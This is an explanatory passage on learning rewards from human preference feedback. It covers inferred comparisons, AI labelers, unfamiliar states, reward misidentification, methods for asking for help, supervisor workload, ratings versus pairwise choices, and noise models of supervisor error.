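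In the champion version, the inferences come in bursts. Suppose the current champion is the best of $n$ clips. If a new clip loses, the learner gains one comparison. If it wins, it must also be better than everything the champion has outranked, so the learner gains $n$ comparisons from one answer. When the clips come in random order, the new one wins with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the average gain is

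$$\frac{1}{n+1}\times n + \frac{n}{n+1}\times 1 = \frac{2n}{n+1},$$

which approaches 2 as $n$ grows. Ten answers give the following numbers of comparisons:

| Method | Clips needed | Worst case | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chain | 11 | 10 | 13 | 55 |
| Champion | 11 | 10 | 16 | 55 |

The best case is when every clip is better than the one before. The chain version gains nothing if the clips alternate between better and worse. If B beats both A and C, for example, those two answers don't determine how A compares with C. The champion version gains nothing if the best clip appears in the first pair, because every later challenger loses.

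These inferences assume that the supervisor never errs, always has a preference and never has cyclic preferences. A single mistake can add several false comparisons. For example, if the champion has outranked nine clips and the supervisor wrongly prefers a mediocre newcomer to it, the learner records ten victories for the newcomer, about half of which may be false. Differences too small to notice can also lead to false inferences. A car owner may be unable to tell 22 from 23 mph, or 23 from 24, yet clearly prefer 24 to 22. If the owner guesses in the first two cases, the learner may infer that they prefer 22 to 24.

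Even correct inferences add no information about the supervisor, because any reward that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The inferred comparisons can still help in training, since a partly trained network may not yet produce all the rankings that the answers imply. Hwang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the reward model fits its data faster with these comparisons. They also show that the comparisons depend on each other, which weakens the guarantee that a good fit will carry over to new clips.

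In tests with a program that made no errors, the champion version scored 29% higher than separate pairs across five walking, running and hopping tasks. Nearly two-thirds of that improvement came from one task, in which a four-legged robot's score rose from 354 to 729. Across six robot-arm tasks, the average success rate rose from 66% to 82%. The chain version improved results by only 10% on the walking, running and hopping tasks and 1% on the robot-arm tasks.

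The researchers also tested the method with 35 people, most of whom adjusted an already trained learner with 20 answers each. Five trained one from scratch with 200 answers, and their learners scored 48% higher with the champion version than with separate pairs. Participants were more satisfied with the champion version. These results suggest the method can tolerate some human error, but five people are too few to establish how much.

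### AI models in the supervisor's place

In most of these experiments, programs answer the questions by calculating from the true reward. They cannot substitute for people, because if a designer could write that reward down, no questions would be needed. An AI model that can interpret images needs only a description of the task to answer the questions.

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave a vision-language model a written goal and pairs of images of the learner's behaviour, and asked which image came closer to the goal. The learner fitted a reward model to the answers and learned several control and manipulation tasks without human comparisons. Images suit tasks such as opening a drawer, where a single frame shows the learner's progress, but they are less useful for judging whether a car braked too sharply, which depends on how the scene changes.

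In *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model labels the pairs first, and a filter sends the uncertain ones to a person. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this matched or exceeded the success rates of earlier methods with as few as half the human answers.

A model can also be confident and wrong, and a filter based on uncertainty would miss those cases. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a program consistently judged the cheetah-like robot by its forward speed alone, so it preferred a clip of the robot sliding forward while lying down to one of it standing still. A robot trained on the program's answers moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over, while one trained on human answers ran more naturally. To find such errors, people have to check some of the confident labels too.

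Human answers are also needed when the right choice depends on the person. A model can detect that a car has merged without a collision, but a task description doesn't specify whether this owner prefers to merge at 22 or 28 mph.

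## States the learner has not seen

A replay shows only states the learner has already visited, but the learner will also have to act in states it has not. A car trained on dry roads will eventually drive on snow, and all the supervisor's past answers will be about dry roads. Training also leads to unfamiliar states, because as the learner improves, its behaviour becomes less like the behaviour the supervisor compared. The learner can generalise from past answers to the new state, ask the supervisor when it arrives there, construct the state in advance and ask about it, or use the supervisor's choices only to decide where to explore.

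### Uncertainty about the supervisor and about the world

In snow, the car may not know how likely a collision is, and it may not know how bad the supervisor considers one. Suppose, as before, that getting past the truck earns 2 points and staying behind it is worth −1. The value of overtaking then depends on both unknowns:

| Chance of a collision | Penalty of 2,000 | Penalty of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
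| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 in 100 | −18 | −48 |

The size of the penalty changes the decision only when the chance is 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000 the car should overtake under either penalty, and at 1 in 100 it should stay behind under either. A question about the penalty is therefore of little use until the car has a rough estimate of the risk, which has to come from test braking or a simulator rather than the owner's preferences.

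Confusing uncertainty about the supervisor with uncertainty about the world leads to errors. If the supervisor picks "slow down" because the road looks slippery, a learner that attributes the answer to a higher penalty will drive too cautiously on dry roads. Disagreement among reward models reflects uncertainty about the supervisor, and disagreement among models of how actions change the state reflects uncertainty about the world. The novelty rule that Myers and colleagues used for comparison responded only to uncertainty about the supervisor, so an icy road alone would not have triggered a question. Both measures can also fail in an unfamiliar state, because models trained on the same data may make the same wrong prediction.

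### Reward models that fit the answers for the wrong reason

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task made by a program. The models then predicted the program's choices on pairs they had not seen, and a learner trained on the rewards they predicted.

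| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding robot's recorded trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward fell as the distance between spoon and mouth grew, but the model learned a reward that fell as the signed difference grew. The signed difference is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In front of the face, both rewards give the same ranking for any pair of clips. If the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 20 and the signed difference is −20, so the model gives this position a higher reward than the mouth itself. As a result, the learner moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

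The new pairs could not reveal the error because they came from the same set of trajectories as the training pairs. The policy produced trajectories outside that set as soon as it started to maximise the learned reward. Its behaviour scored higher under the learned rewards than that of a policy trained on the true reward (45 against 3 for reaching), so poor policy training was not the cause.

Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. The reaching robot's reward model received joint angles and speeds, which had no effect on the true reward, and the learner trained with it folded the arm and spun it. Removing these inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out pairs poorly predicted the quality of the policy, and that raising that accuracy sometimes made the policy worse.

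*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error *reward confusion* and compares it with an error in the video game CoinRun, where learners can end up running right instead of going for the coin. Because the coin is always on the right, comparing recorded runs cannot distinguish the two goals.

All the comparisons in the robot tasks took place before the policy was trained. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the supervisor continues to compare clips during training, so they would soon see a clip of the spoon behind the patient's head and reject it. But the robot would first have to make that movement, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a patient.

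### Extending past answers

The easiest way to handle an unfamiliar state is to predict what the supervisor would have answered. Every reward model does this, and some methods also estimate when the prediction is unreliable. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a person watches replays from two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing, and marks individual actions and states as good or bad. The person can also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a replay. The labels apply to single items rather than pairs, but the learner extends them to new states much as it would extend comparisons.

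A network with ten output branches for actions and ten for states learns to predict the labels. The branches share their early layers, and each trains on a different random sample of the labels. If the branches agree closely enough, the learner receives a small bonus for taking the predicted best action or reaching a state predicted to be good. The bonus is added to the game's own score:

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{action}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{state}}.$$

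Training began with 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, and the person added more during training. Over five runs, the learner averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21% more than a human expert. A standard algorithm without human labels had reached 70.5. In Skiing, the learner equalled the expert. A version with a single branch per type of label, which could not detect disagreement, scored below the expert in Bowling and varied more between runs.

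These results do not show that the learner could recognise unfamiliar states. The best setting in Bowling accepted about 97% of the action predictions. The printed formula for confidence in an action is also odd, because it uses the standard deviation of the action numbers that the branches pick. If the four actions are numbered in the order the paper lists them (do nothing, up, down, fire), an even split between "up" and "down" has a standard deviation of 0.53, while an even split between "do nothing" and "fire" has one of 1.58, although the branches disagree just as much. The best setting accepted anything below 1, so a learner that followed the formula would have accepted a prediction even when half the branches favoured the opposite move.

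The game score provides a second safeguard, since a learner misled by a wrong bonus still loses points. A learner trained only on comparisons lacks this safeguard. Xiao and colleagues warn that even with the score, the learner may circle through the same states to collect bonuses early in training, when the labels cover few situations. They prevented this by penalising the learner when the screen barely changed.

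*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) extends a different kind of answer, called *relative feedback*. The supervisor sees an action and indicates how to improve it, for example by turning further left. A neural network $\phi$ learns to predict this correction for any state $s$ and action $a$. The learner then applies the network repeatedly to its own proposed action:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k).$$

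The correction stops when the action hardly changes or after a fixed number of steps. In a new state, the network can correct actions in place of the supervisor. During training, the corrected actions guide the learner in every second run, so that it finds rewards it would rarely reach by itself.

In a simulated task where a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal without collisions, the learner succeeded with 350 to 500 corrections but needed almost ten times as many good/bad labels. A program gave both kinds of feedback. Schiavi and colleagues then gave 500 answers themselves in under 40 minutes, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". The resulting policy steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

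The method worked less well when the surroundings changed a lot. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and corrections raised it to 82%. They also moved the trained robot to a building with doorways and narrow corridors, which its training environments had lacked:

| Policy in the new building | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
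| No corrections | 68% | 4% |
| Learned corrections of up to 60° | 65% | 8% |
| Learned corrections of up to 180° | 61% | 21% |
| Corrections by a route planner of up to 60° | 73% | 3% |
| Corrections by a route planner of up to 180° | 93% | 3% |

The route planner's results show that large corrections could have solved the task, but the network had not learned the right ones. Each correction also moves the action further from the actions the supervisor judged, so errors build up. Limiting the size of the corrections reduces the harm but also prevents the turns the robot needed.

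### Asking on arrival

The learner can ask for the answer instead of predicting it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which lets a robot controlled by a language model decide when to ask. For example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each.

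Language models are often confident and wrong, so KnowNo does not take these probabilities at face value. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that checks them against examples with known answers:

1. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios and mark the correct option in each.
2. For each scenario they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model did badly.
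3. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off $\hat q$ that leaves the desired share at or below it. For a target of 85%, this is the 341st lowest of the 400.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl, 0.3 to the metal one and less than 0.1 to everything else, the robot asks which bowl. If it gives 0.9 to the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead without asking.

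The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any place among the 401. The chance that it is among the 341 lowest is therefore at least 341/401, or 85%, and in that case the correct option is among those the robot keeps. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot makes a wrong plan in at most 15% of scenarios. The researchers use a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets they might have collected.

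This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, the robot still met its target in a kitchen task, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for the original model. For tasks with several steps, where each action affects what the robot encounters next, they treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by its least confident step.

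The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. A score from a kitchen unlike any of the 400 examples may not follow the same pattern, so its rank is no longer random. The model may give a wrong option a score of 0.9 there, and the robot will act without asking. In the driving example, a car calibrated on dry roads has no guarantee in snow, where one is most needed.

Even when conditions don't change, the guarantee applies only to the average across scenarios. If one scenario in ten is unusual, a robot that succeeds in 91% of ordinary scenarios and 31% of unusual ones still succeeds in 85% overall. Someone who mostly encounters the unusual scenarios will see a success rate far below the stated one.

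When every option the model writes is bad, the person can choose the fifth option and provide the right action, provided the robot has kept that option. If the robot has kept several options and all are wrong, the person stops the robot, and the task counts as a failure. If it has kept a single wrong option, the person isn't asked. A plain action query with two choices doesn't let the supervisor reject both, so the answer records only which of two bad actions the supervisor disliked less. A kitchen robot can stop safely, but stopping a car on a motorway may be more dangerous than either option.

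The guarantee also covers only the plan, not its outcome. Asking which bowl to use tells the robot which one the person wants, but does not make the arm more likely to pick it up. In the kitchen trials, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

If no listed option is good, the supervisor can take control. In *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot hands over control when a classifier predicts that its next action would differ much from the supervisor's. The supervisor then steers until the robot's proposed action is close to their own again. The system adds small random errors to the supervisor's movements so that the robot also gets examples of how to recover in nearby states. Taking control requires a supervisor who can do the task, a requirement that comparisons were meant to avoid. But Hoque and colleagues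 note that people may find it hard to judge what is right in states far from any they would visit themselves, unless they can interact with the environment.

### Creating the state for the question

In ReQueST, a method that Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Rahtz and colleagues took up in 2022, the learner synthesises hypothetical trajectories for a person to evaluate, such as a car skidding on snow. The learner can thus find out that a behaviour is unacceptable without carrying it out. But a synthesised trajectory is only as accurate as the model that generates it. If the model gives tyres as much grip on snow as on dry asphalt, the replay shows the car stopping in time, and the supervisor approves of braking that would end in a crash.

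Another way to create new states is to change the surroundings in a simulator. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, give the example of a delivery robot that has to learn which surfaces its owner wants it to avoid. If every route to the customer is paved, no pair of routes can reveal what the owner thinks of grass. CRED therefore selects the surroundings and the trajectories together:

1. It describes a trajectory by features, such as its length and the distance on each surface, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them.
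2. It draws many possible sets of weights from its current beliefs and keeps the ones that differ most.
3. For each set, it calculates the best trajectory, as if those were the owner's true preferences.
4. It selects the pair of trajectories with the highest mutual information.
5. It repeats this in different simulated surroundings, for example with grass replaced by gravel, and searches for the ones that produce the most informative pair.

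One possible owner hates asphalt and another only wants a short route. On a map where the shortest route has no asphalt, both would choose the same trajectory, so the learner could not tell them apart. If the simulator turns part of that route into asphalt, the two owners would choose different routes, so one answer shows which preference the owner has. The same idea could prevent the error in CoinRun, since a run with the coin on the left distinguishes "go right" from "get the coin".

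In tests with simulated users, the correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.91 to 0.998, depending on the task. A method that stayed in one environment and showed variations of its current best policy levelled off at about 0.6. Drawing environments at random usually gave worse results than searching for informative ones.

Tung's group then recruited 25 people, who answered six queries per task. One task was to carry a cup across a table without passing over electronics, and the other was to deliver food without crossing asphalt. The comparison methods were random behaviour in random environments and variations of the current best policy.

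| Median correlation with the true reward | CRED | Random behaviour and environments | Current best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivering food | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

CRED's differences from the other methods were all statistically significant, except its difference from random behaviour in the cup task. Participants also rated CRED's questions as easier to answer. The researchers had told participants what to prefer, so the study measures how quickly CRED recovers an assigned preference. A correlation of 0.78 also does not show that the robot would choose the right route on a new map.

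The designers must decide in advance which features count and which parts of the environment can vary. Tung and colleagues varied the surfaces among about five known types. A robot that encountered ice would have no weight for it, and searching over the listed surfaces would never produce a question about ice.

### Using choices only to steer exploration

In all these methods, a wrong answer can end up in the policy. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using human answers only to decide where the learner explores. Its method, HuGE, applies to tasks where the learner must reach a particular goal state, such as a finished stack of blocks.

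The supervisor sees two states the learner has visited and picks the one closer to the goal. From these choices, the learner fits an estimated distance $f(s)$ with the Bradley-Terry model. It then selects a visited state, returns there and tries random actions to reach new states. The chance of selecting a state is proportional to $e^{-\alpha f(s)}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the estimates affect the selection. With $\alpha = 1$ and three states at estimated distances of 1, 2 and 5, the chances are 72%, 27% and 1%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they are 57%, 35% and 8%. If the supervisor's answers wrongly place the most promising state at distance 5, the learner still sometimes returns to it.

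The policy learns from the resulting trajectories by *hindsight relabelling*. The learner labels each trajectory with the states it reached and trains a policy that takes the desired goal as an input. If a car sets out for the next town but ends up at a petrol station, the drive is still a valid example of how to reach the petrol station. This step doesn't use human answers, so once exploration reaches the real goal, the learner has an example of how to get there even if the supervisor made mistakes along the way.

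On six simulated tasks where a program gave the answers, HuGE did better than a learner that turned the same kind of answers into a reward. Adding large random errors to the answers slowed HuGE down, but it still solved the task. Torne and colleagues then collected 2,678 answers for a kitchen task from 109 people in 13 countries. Most were asked for about 30 answers, which took under two minutes. HuGE did better with these answers than with the program's. A real robot arm that started from five demonstrations learned to pick up and place an object from about 130 answers given over 20 hours.

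Torne and colleagues argue that the learner would eventually find the best policy even with no useful answers. In a large environment this may take too long to be useful, and they describe undirected exploration there as intractable. HuGE also has to visit unfamiliar states by taking random actions, so it offers no protection against dangerous states.

Separating the answers from the policy has another drawback. The supervisor's wishes affect only the goal, not how the learner reaches it. If a car reaches the next town by tailgating all the way, hindsight relabelling treats the drive as a good example. The supervisor cannot object, because the supervisor was asked only which state is closer to the town.

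### When no new state can be visited

Sometimes the learner has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot try new actions. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) study this case in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using a method called OPRL. It selects pairs of clips from the recordings, usually those on which its reward models disagree most, and asks a person to compare them. It then uses the fitted reward model to label every recorded step and trains a policy on the labelled recordings. Neither the questions nor the training puts anyone at risk, because both use only existing recordings.

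The policy can still do something that no recording shows in full. In one test, the recordings contained only trips between random points in an open area, and the supervisor wanted the learner to circle the area counterclockwise. No trip was a complete circle, but the learner joined suitable fragments from different trips and circled indefinitely. All six participants in a user study taught this behaviour successfully. In another test, recordings of random actions showed a pole balancing on a cart for an average of 23 out of 200 steps, and the learned policy balanced it for 111.

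In this setting, a policy can perform well even if the learner has learned nothing about the supervisor. Shin and colleagues replaced all the rewards in several standard sets of recordings with zero or a constant, and often got equally good policies. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the policy trained with the true reward scored 1,152 and the one trained with a constant reward scored 1,193. The training algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is already good, the policy will be too. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend testing on random or mixed recordings, where a meaningless reward leads to clearly worse policies.

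In this setting the learner can reduce its uncertainty about what the supervisor prefers, but not about how the world behaves. It also cannot test whether its reward model has fitted the wrong feature, because the policy never runs during training. A supervisor can use recordings of dry roads to teach a car to keep a longer distance from the truck ahead, but neither the recordings nor the supervisor's answers show how far the car takes to stop on snow.

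## How much effort the questions cost people

Researchers usually compare methods by the number of answers each one needs. But a supervisor also spends time on every answer, may have to interrupt other work to give it, and may find it tiring. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose one method teaches a car to overtake with 700 choices between short clips, at 4 seconds each, and another does so with 150 ratings of whole manoeuvres, which take 12 seconds each because the recordings are longer. These figures are invented, although contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments typically took 4 seconds per choice.

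| | Choices | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 700 | 150 |
| Seconds per answer | 4 | 12 |
| Total time | 47 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total time if each answer also interrupts other work for 10 seconds | 163 minutes | 55 minutes |

The ratings required about a fifth as many answers as the choices, but almost two-thirds as much time. If each rating took 20 seconds, the ratings would take 50 minutes, which is longer than the choices would take. Interruptions matter most when the questions come during a drive, since people can watch replays later.

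### Measuring workload

To measure how demanding a task feels, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. The original procedure weights the six ratings by their importance to the task, but many researchers take a simple average, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher score means a heavier load, so rating one's performance as better lowers it. The score covers the whole session rather than individual answers.

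*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 publications on robots that learn from people. Eight counted the answers, five measured mental workload and one examined the timing of feedback. Half had fewer than 25 participants. Sessions tend to be short. Tung and colleagues asked only six questions per task, and compared only three methods to avoid tiring their participants. Such studies provide little evidence of how people would feel after giving the thousands of answers that some methods need.

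### Choosing compared with guiding a robot

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot starts with ten demonstrations that neglect one feature of the task, such as the distance to the person. It may then conclude that the distance doesn't matter, and waste its early questions correcting this mistake. The researchers tested two remedies:

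- With an *informed prior*, the robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it concluded about the neglected one, and assumes that irrelevant objects such as an apple don't matter. It then selects pairs by mutual information, so the two trajectories differ mainly in the neglected feature.
- With an *explanation*, the robot tells the supervisor which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it.

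Twelve people tried all four combinations, making 20 choices with each. A program had produced the faulty demonstrations, so participants only compared trajectories.

| | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 = most preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The explanation and the informed prior improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and using both improved it most. The informed prior made the answers more useful, but only the explanation reduced workload. The differences in rank were not statistically significant. Some participants disliked having to focus on one feature, and one was unsure how much weight to give it relative to the other features.

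In simulations where the demonstrations neglected a single feature, learning with explanations improved quickly and then got worse, because the learner couldn't infer from answers about distance alone how to balance distance against everything else. The human study assumed that the robot had correctly identified the neglected feature, and the researchers told participants what to prefer.

To compare choosing with demonstrating, Merker and colleagues used workload scores from another study by their group, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). In that study, 12 other people guided a real robot arm through the task by hand. Demonstrations took about 15 to 17 seconds on average. Average workload was between 25.6 and 28.3, depending on how the robot asked for help. Naming the neglected feature did not significantly reduce workload, probably because people still had to move the arm in the same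 way.

| Average score after an explanation (0–100) | Choosing | Guiding the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in overall workload. Merker and colleagues found no evidence that choosing took more mental effort. But with 12 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from about 9 points in favour of guiding the arm to about 15 in favour of choosing. The groups also did different amounts of work before scoring it. One made 20 choices on a screen, while the other gave six demonstrations, with some practice, on a real arm.

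### The case for scores

Other kinds of feedback besides pairwise choice can spare a supervisor physical work. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) raise three objections to pairwise choice. Having to prefer one of two clips can be a burden. Each answer compares only those two clips, so it doesn't show how either ranks among all the others. And methods often use short clips to get more training examples, which makes the comparison more ambiguous.

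If a car tailgates in one clip and drifts out of its lane in the other, a supervisor may find it hard to say which is better but easy to give both a low score. Even an answer of "equal" would not show that both are bad.

In Liu and colleagues' method, the supervisor gives each complete trajectory a score from 0 to 10. The learner turns the scores back into preferences, so 300 scores produce up to 44,850 pairs. Many of these pairs are redundant, like the comparisons that SeqRank infers from a chain of answers. But scores also indicate how far apart two trajectories are, and the learner treats a preference as more certain when the difference is larger:

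$$\text{certainty} = 1 - \frac{1}{2(|s_1 - s_2| + 2)^2}.$$

The formula gives a 99% certainty that a trajectory scoring 8 is preferred to one scoring 3, and 92% for scores of 6.5 and 6. With the settings the paper reports, the certainty never falls below 87.5%, so the learner still weights small score differences heavily. The paper nevertheless describes the certainty as approaching 50% for similar scores.

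With a program as supervisor, this method matched or exceeded PEBBLE on four simulated tasks with less than a third as many answers. A score usually required watching 300 steps, as much viewing as three choices between two 50-step clips, so needing fewer answers would not necessarily save a person two-thirds of the time. In a small test with human users, about 300 scores were enough to teach a robot arm to press a button. The paper gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another.

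White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared ratings with pairwise choices. Twenty people spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs, in random order. All clips lasted one to two seconds. Participants gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 choices per minute, so a rating took 4.3 seconds and a choice 6.9, which is less than twice as long even though a choice involved two clips.

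For a cheetah-like robot, choices took more than twice as long as ratings, mainly because many of the pairs looked very similar. Participants generally found choosing more demanding and more discouraging, yet they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred choosing because it was more challenging. Learners trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on choices, or better. The study had only six or seven people per task, too few to establish how large that advantage is.

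In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both. Participants could replay or skip a clip and choose how many rating categories to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The learner draws one clip from each of a person's categories and trains its reward model to put those clips in the right order, so participants don't have to use the same scale.

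Participants reported a low overall workload, averaging 2.05 on a version of the NASA-TLX that runs from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were 2.29 for both mental demand and effort, 1.71 for feeling hurried, 1.57 for physical demand and 1.29 for insecurity. They rated their success at 4.86 on average. The researchers introduced the questionnaire partway through the study, so the first three participants did not fill it in. The averages are consistent with seven questionnaires from the other five people, some of whom may have completed one for each robot.

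A score of 2.05 on this scale corresponds to about 17 out of 100, almost the same as the score for choices with explanations in Merker and colleagues' study. But the two studies used different tasks, participants and wording, and nobody in Kharyal and colleagues' study made choices. The result suggests that rating clips is not very demanding, but it is not evidence that rating is easier than choosing.

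### Ties, skips and rankings

Pairwise methods can remove some of these burdens without asking for scores, by letting the supervisor declare a tie or skip a pair instead of inventing a preference. A tie also indicates to the learner that the two clips are close in value. A skip usually provides no information, even though the supervisor has already spent time watching both clips.

Rankings address the objection that each answer covers only one pair. A supervisor who ranks five clips provides ten comparisons after watching just those five, while ten separate pairs would show twenty. But the supervisor has to remember all five or replay some of them, and the ranking doesn't show whether even the best clip is good. Kharyal and colleagues also describe a method by Wilde and colleagues (2021) in which people mark how strongly they prefer one option. The learner learned more from these graded answers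 than from plain choices.

A supervisor who gives scores has to keep to the same standard throughout training, a problem that pairwise choices avoid. A lane change that earns a 7 early in training may earn only a 4 once the car drives well. Liu and colleagues therefore show the supervisor four earlier trajectories with their scores, which the supervisor can revise. This helps keep the scores consistent, but it brings back some of the work of comparing. Kharyal and colleagues instead merge the lowest rating categories as better behaviour appears during training.

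White and colleagues suggest using ratings first and choices later. Ratings can quickly separate good behaviour from bad, but ratings with only two categories can't show which of two good clips is better. Choices can, although people take longest to compare clips that are similar.

### Who should start the question

The effort also depends on whether the learner interrupts the supervisor or waits for them to offer feedback. Coroiu and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 44 people, who sorted objects from crates that a robot delivered and removed. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot kept enough distance from others. For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the question themselves whenever they wanted.

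People who received prompts gave 9.2 answers on average, and those who decided for themselves gave 5.2. The researchers found no clear difference in workload or in seconds per answer, and concluded that prompting produces more data without extra effort. Prompted people did spend more time in total, since they gave more answers at about the same speed.

The additional answers were less informative. When people were prompted, 93% of answers were positive, compared with 78% when they chose when to answer. Unprompted answers also agreed much better with how safe people later said they had felt. A prompt can arrive when nothing is wrong, whereas people who choose when to answer can respond as soon as a robot passes too close.

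The prompts may have been at a particular disadvantage because they appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which could encourage a positive answer. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so participants could reasonably call its distance sufficient. Waiting for people to respond risks getting no feedback, and the researchers had to exclude four of the original 48 participants for this reason.

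These were judgements of one robot's behaviour, not pairwise choices. The learner has a better reason to start an action query, because it can identify which decision it is uncertain about. Participants in Myers and colleagues' driving study noticed when the learner timed its questions well. But the learner does not detect when its behaviour has made someone uneasy. A system could let the supervisor mark such a moment, then use the recording in a later trajectory query.

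### What the time of an answer reveals

The time a supervisor takes to choose could also provide information without any extra effort from them. White and colleagues' participants took longer to choose when the clips were similar, so a quick answer may indicate a strong preference.

Psychologists often describe such decisions with the *drift diffusion model*. A person gathers noisy evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold $a$ on either side. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$, which grows with the difference in value. With the noise scaled to 1, the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

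$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

The formula for $P$ is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the drift in place of the difference in value. Setting $a = 1$ gives the following results, in arbitrary units of time:

| Strength of preference $v$ | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

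A supervisor with a preference of strength 2 makes an error about once in 56 choices, and one with a preference of strength 4 about once in 3,000. A few choices are hardly enough to distinguish the two supervisors, but the second answers about twice as fast. Response times are therefore most useful for easy questions, where the choices contain little information about preference strength.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used human response times to improve learning from pairwise choices, and *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning the strength of preferences, cites their work. Response times are noisier in practice than in the model. A supervisor may answer slowly because the clip is long, the scene is confusing or the phone rang. The learner would have to separate viewing time from decision time and compare each person's response times mainly with others from the same person.

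## Mistakes supervisors make when they compare

A supervisor can answer quickly and still pick the worse of two drives. If the drives are nearly equal, the mistake itself does little harm. But the learner uses each answer to decide what to show next, so a wrong answer can also lead to worse questions. Akrour and colleagues examined this effect in *Programming by Feedback*, using a learner that allows for mistakes.

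### The ridge noise model

The method keeps *APRIL*'s loop, in which the supervisor compares each new trajectory with their memory of the best one so far. But *APRIL* treated every ranking as correct, while the new method allows for mistakes when it updates the probability of each possible set of weights. It does this with a *ridge noise model*. Let $z$ be the amount by which the first trajectory is better than the second according to the supervisor's own weights. The supervisor never errs if the difference is larger than a threshold $\delta$. Otherwise they choose the first trajectory with probability

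$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\delta + z}{2\delta}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.5, a supervisor correctly judges a difference of 0.1 60% of the time and a difference of 0.4 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, the chance of a mistake shrinks as the difference grows but never reaches zero.

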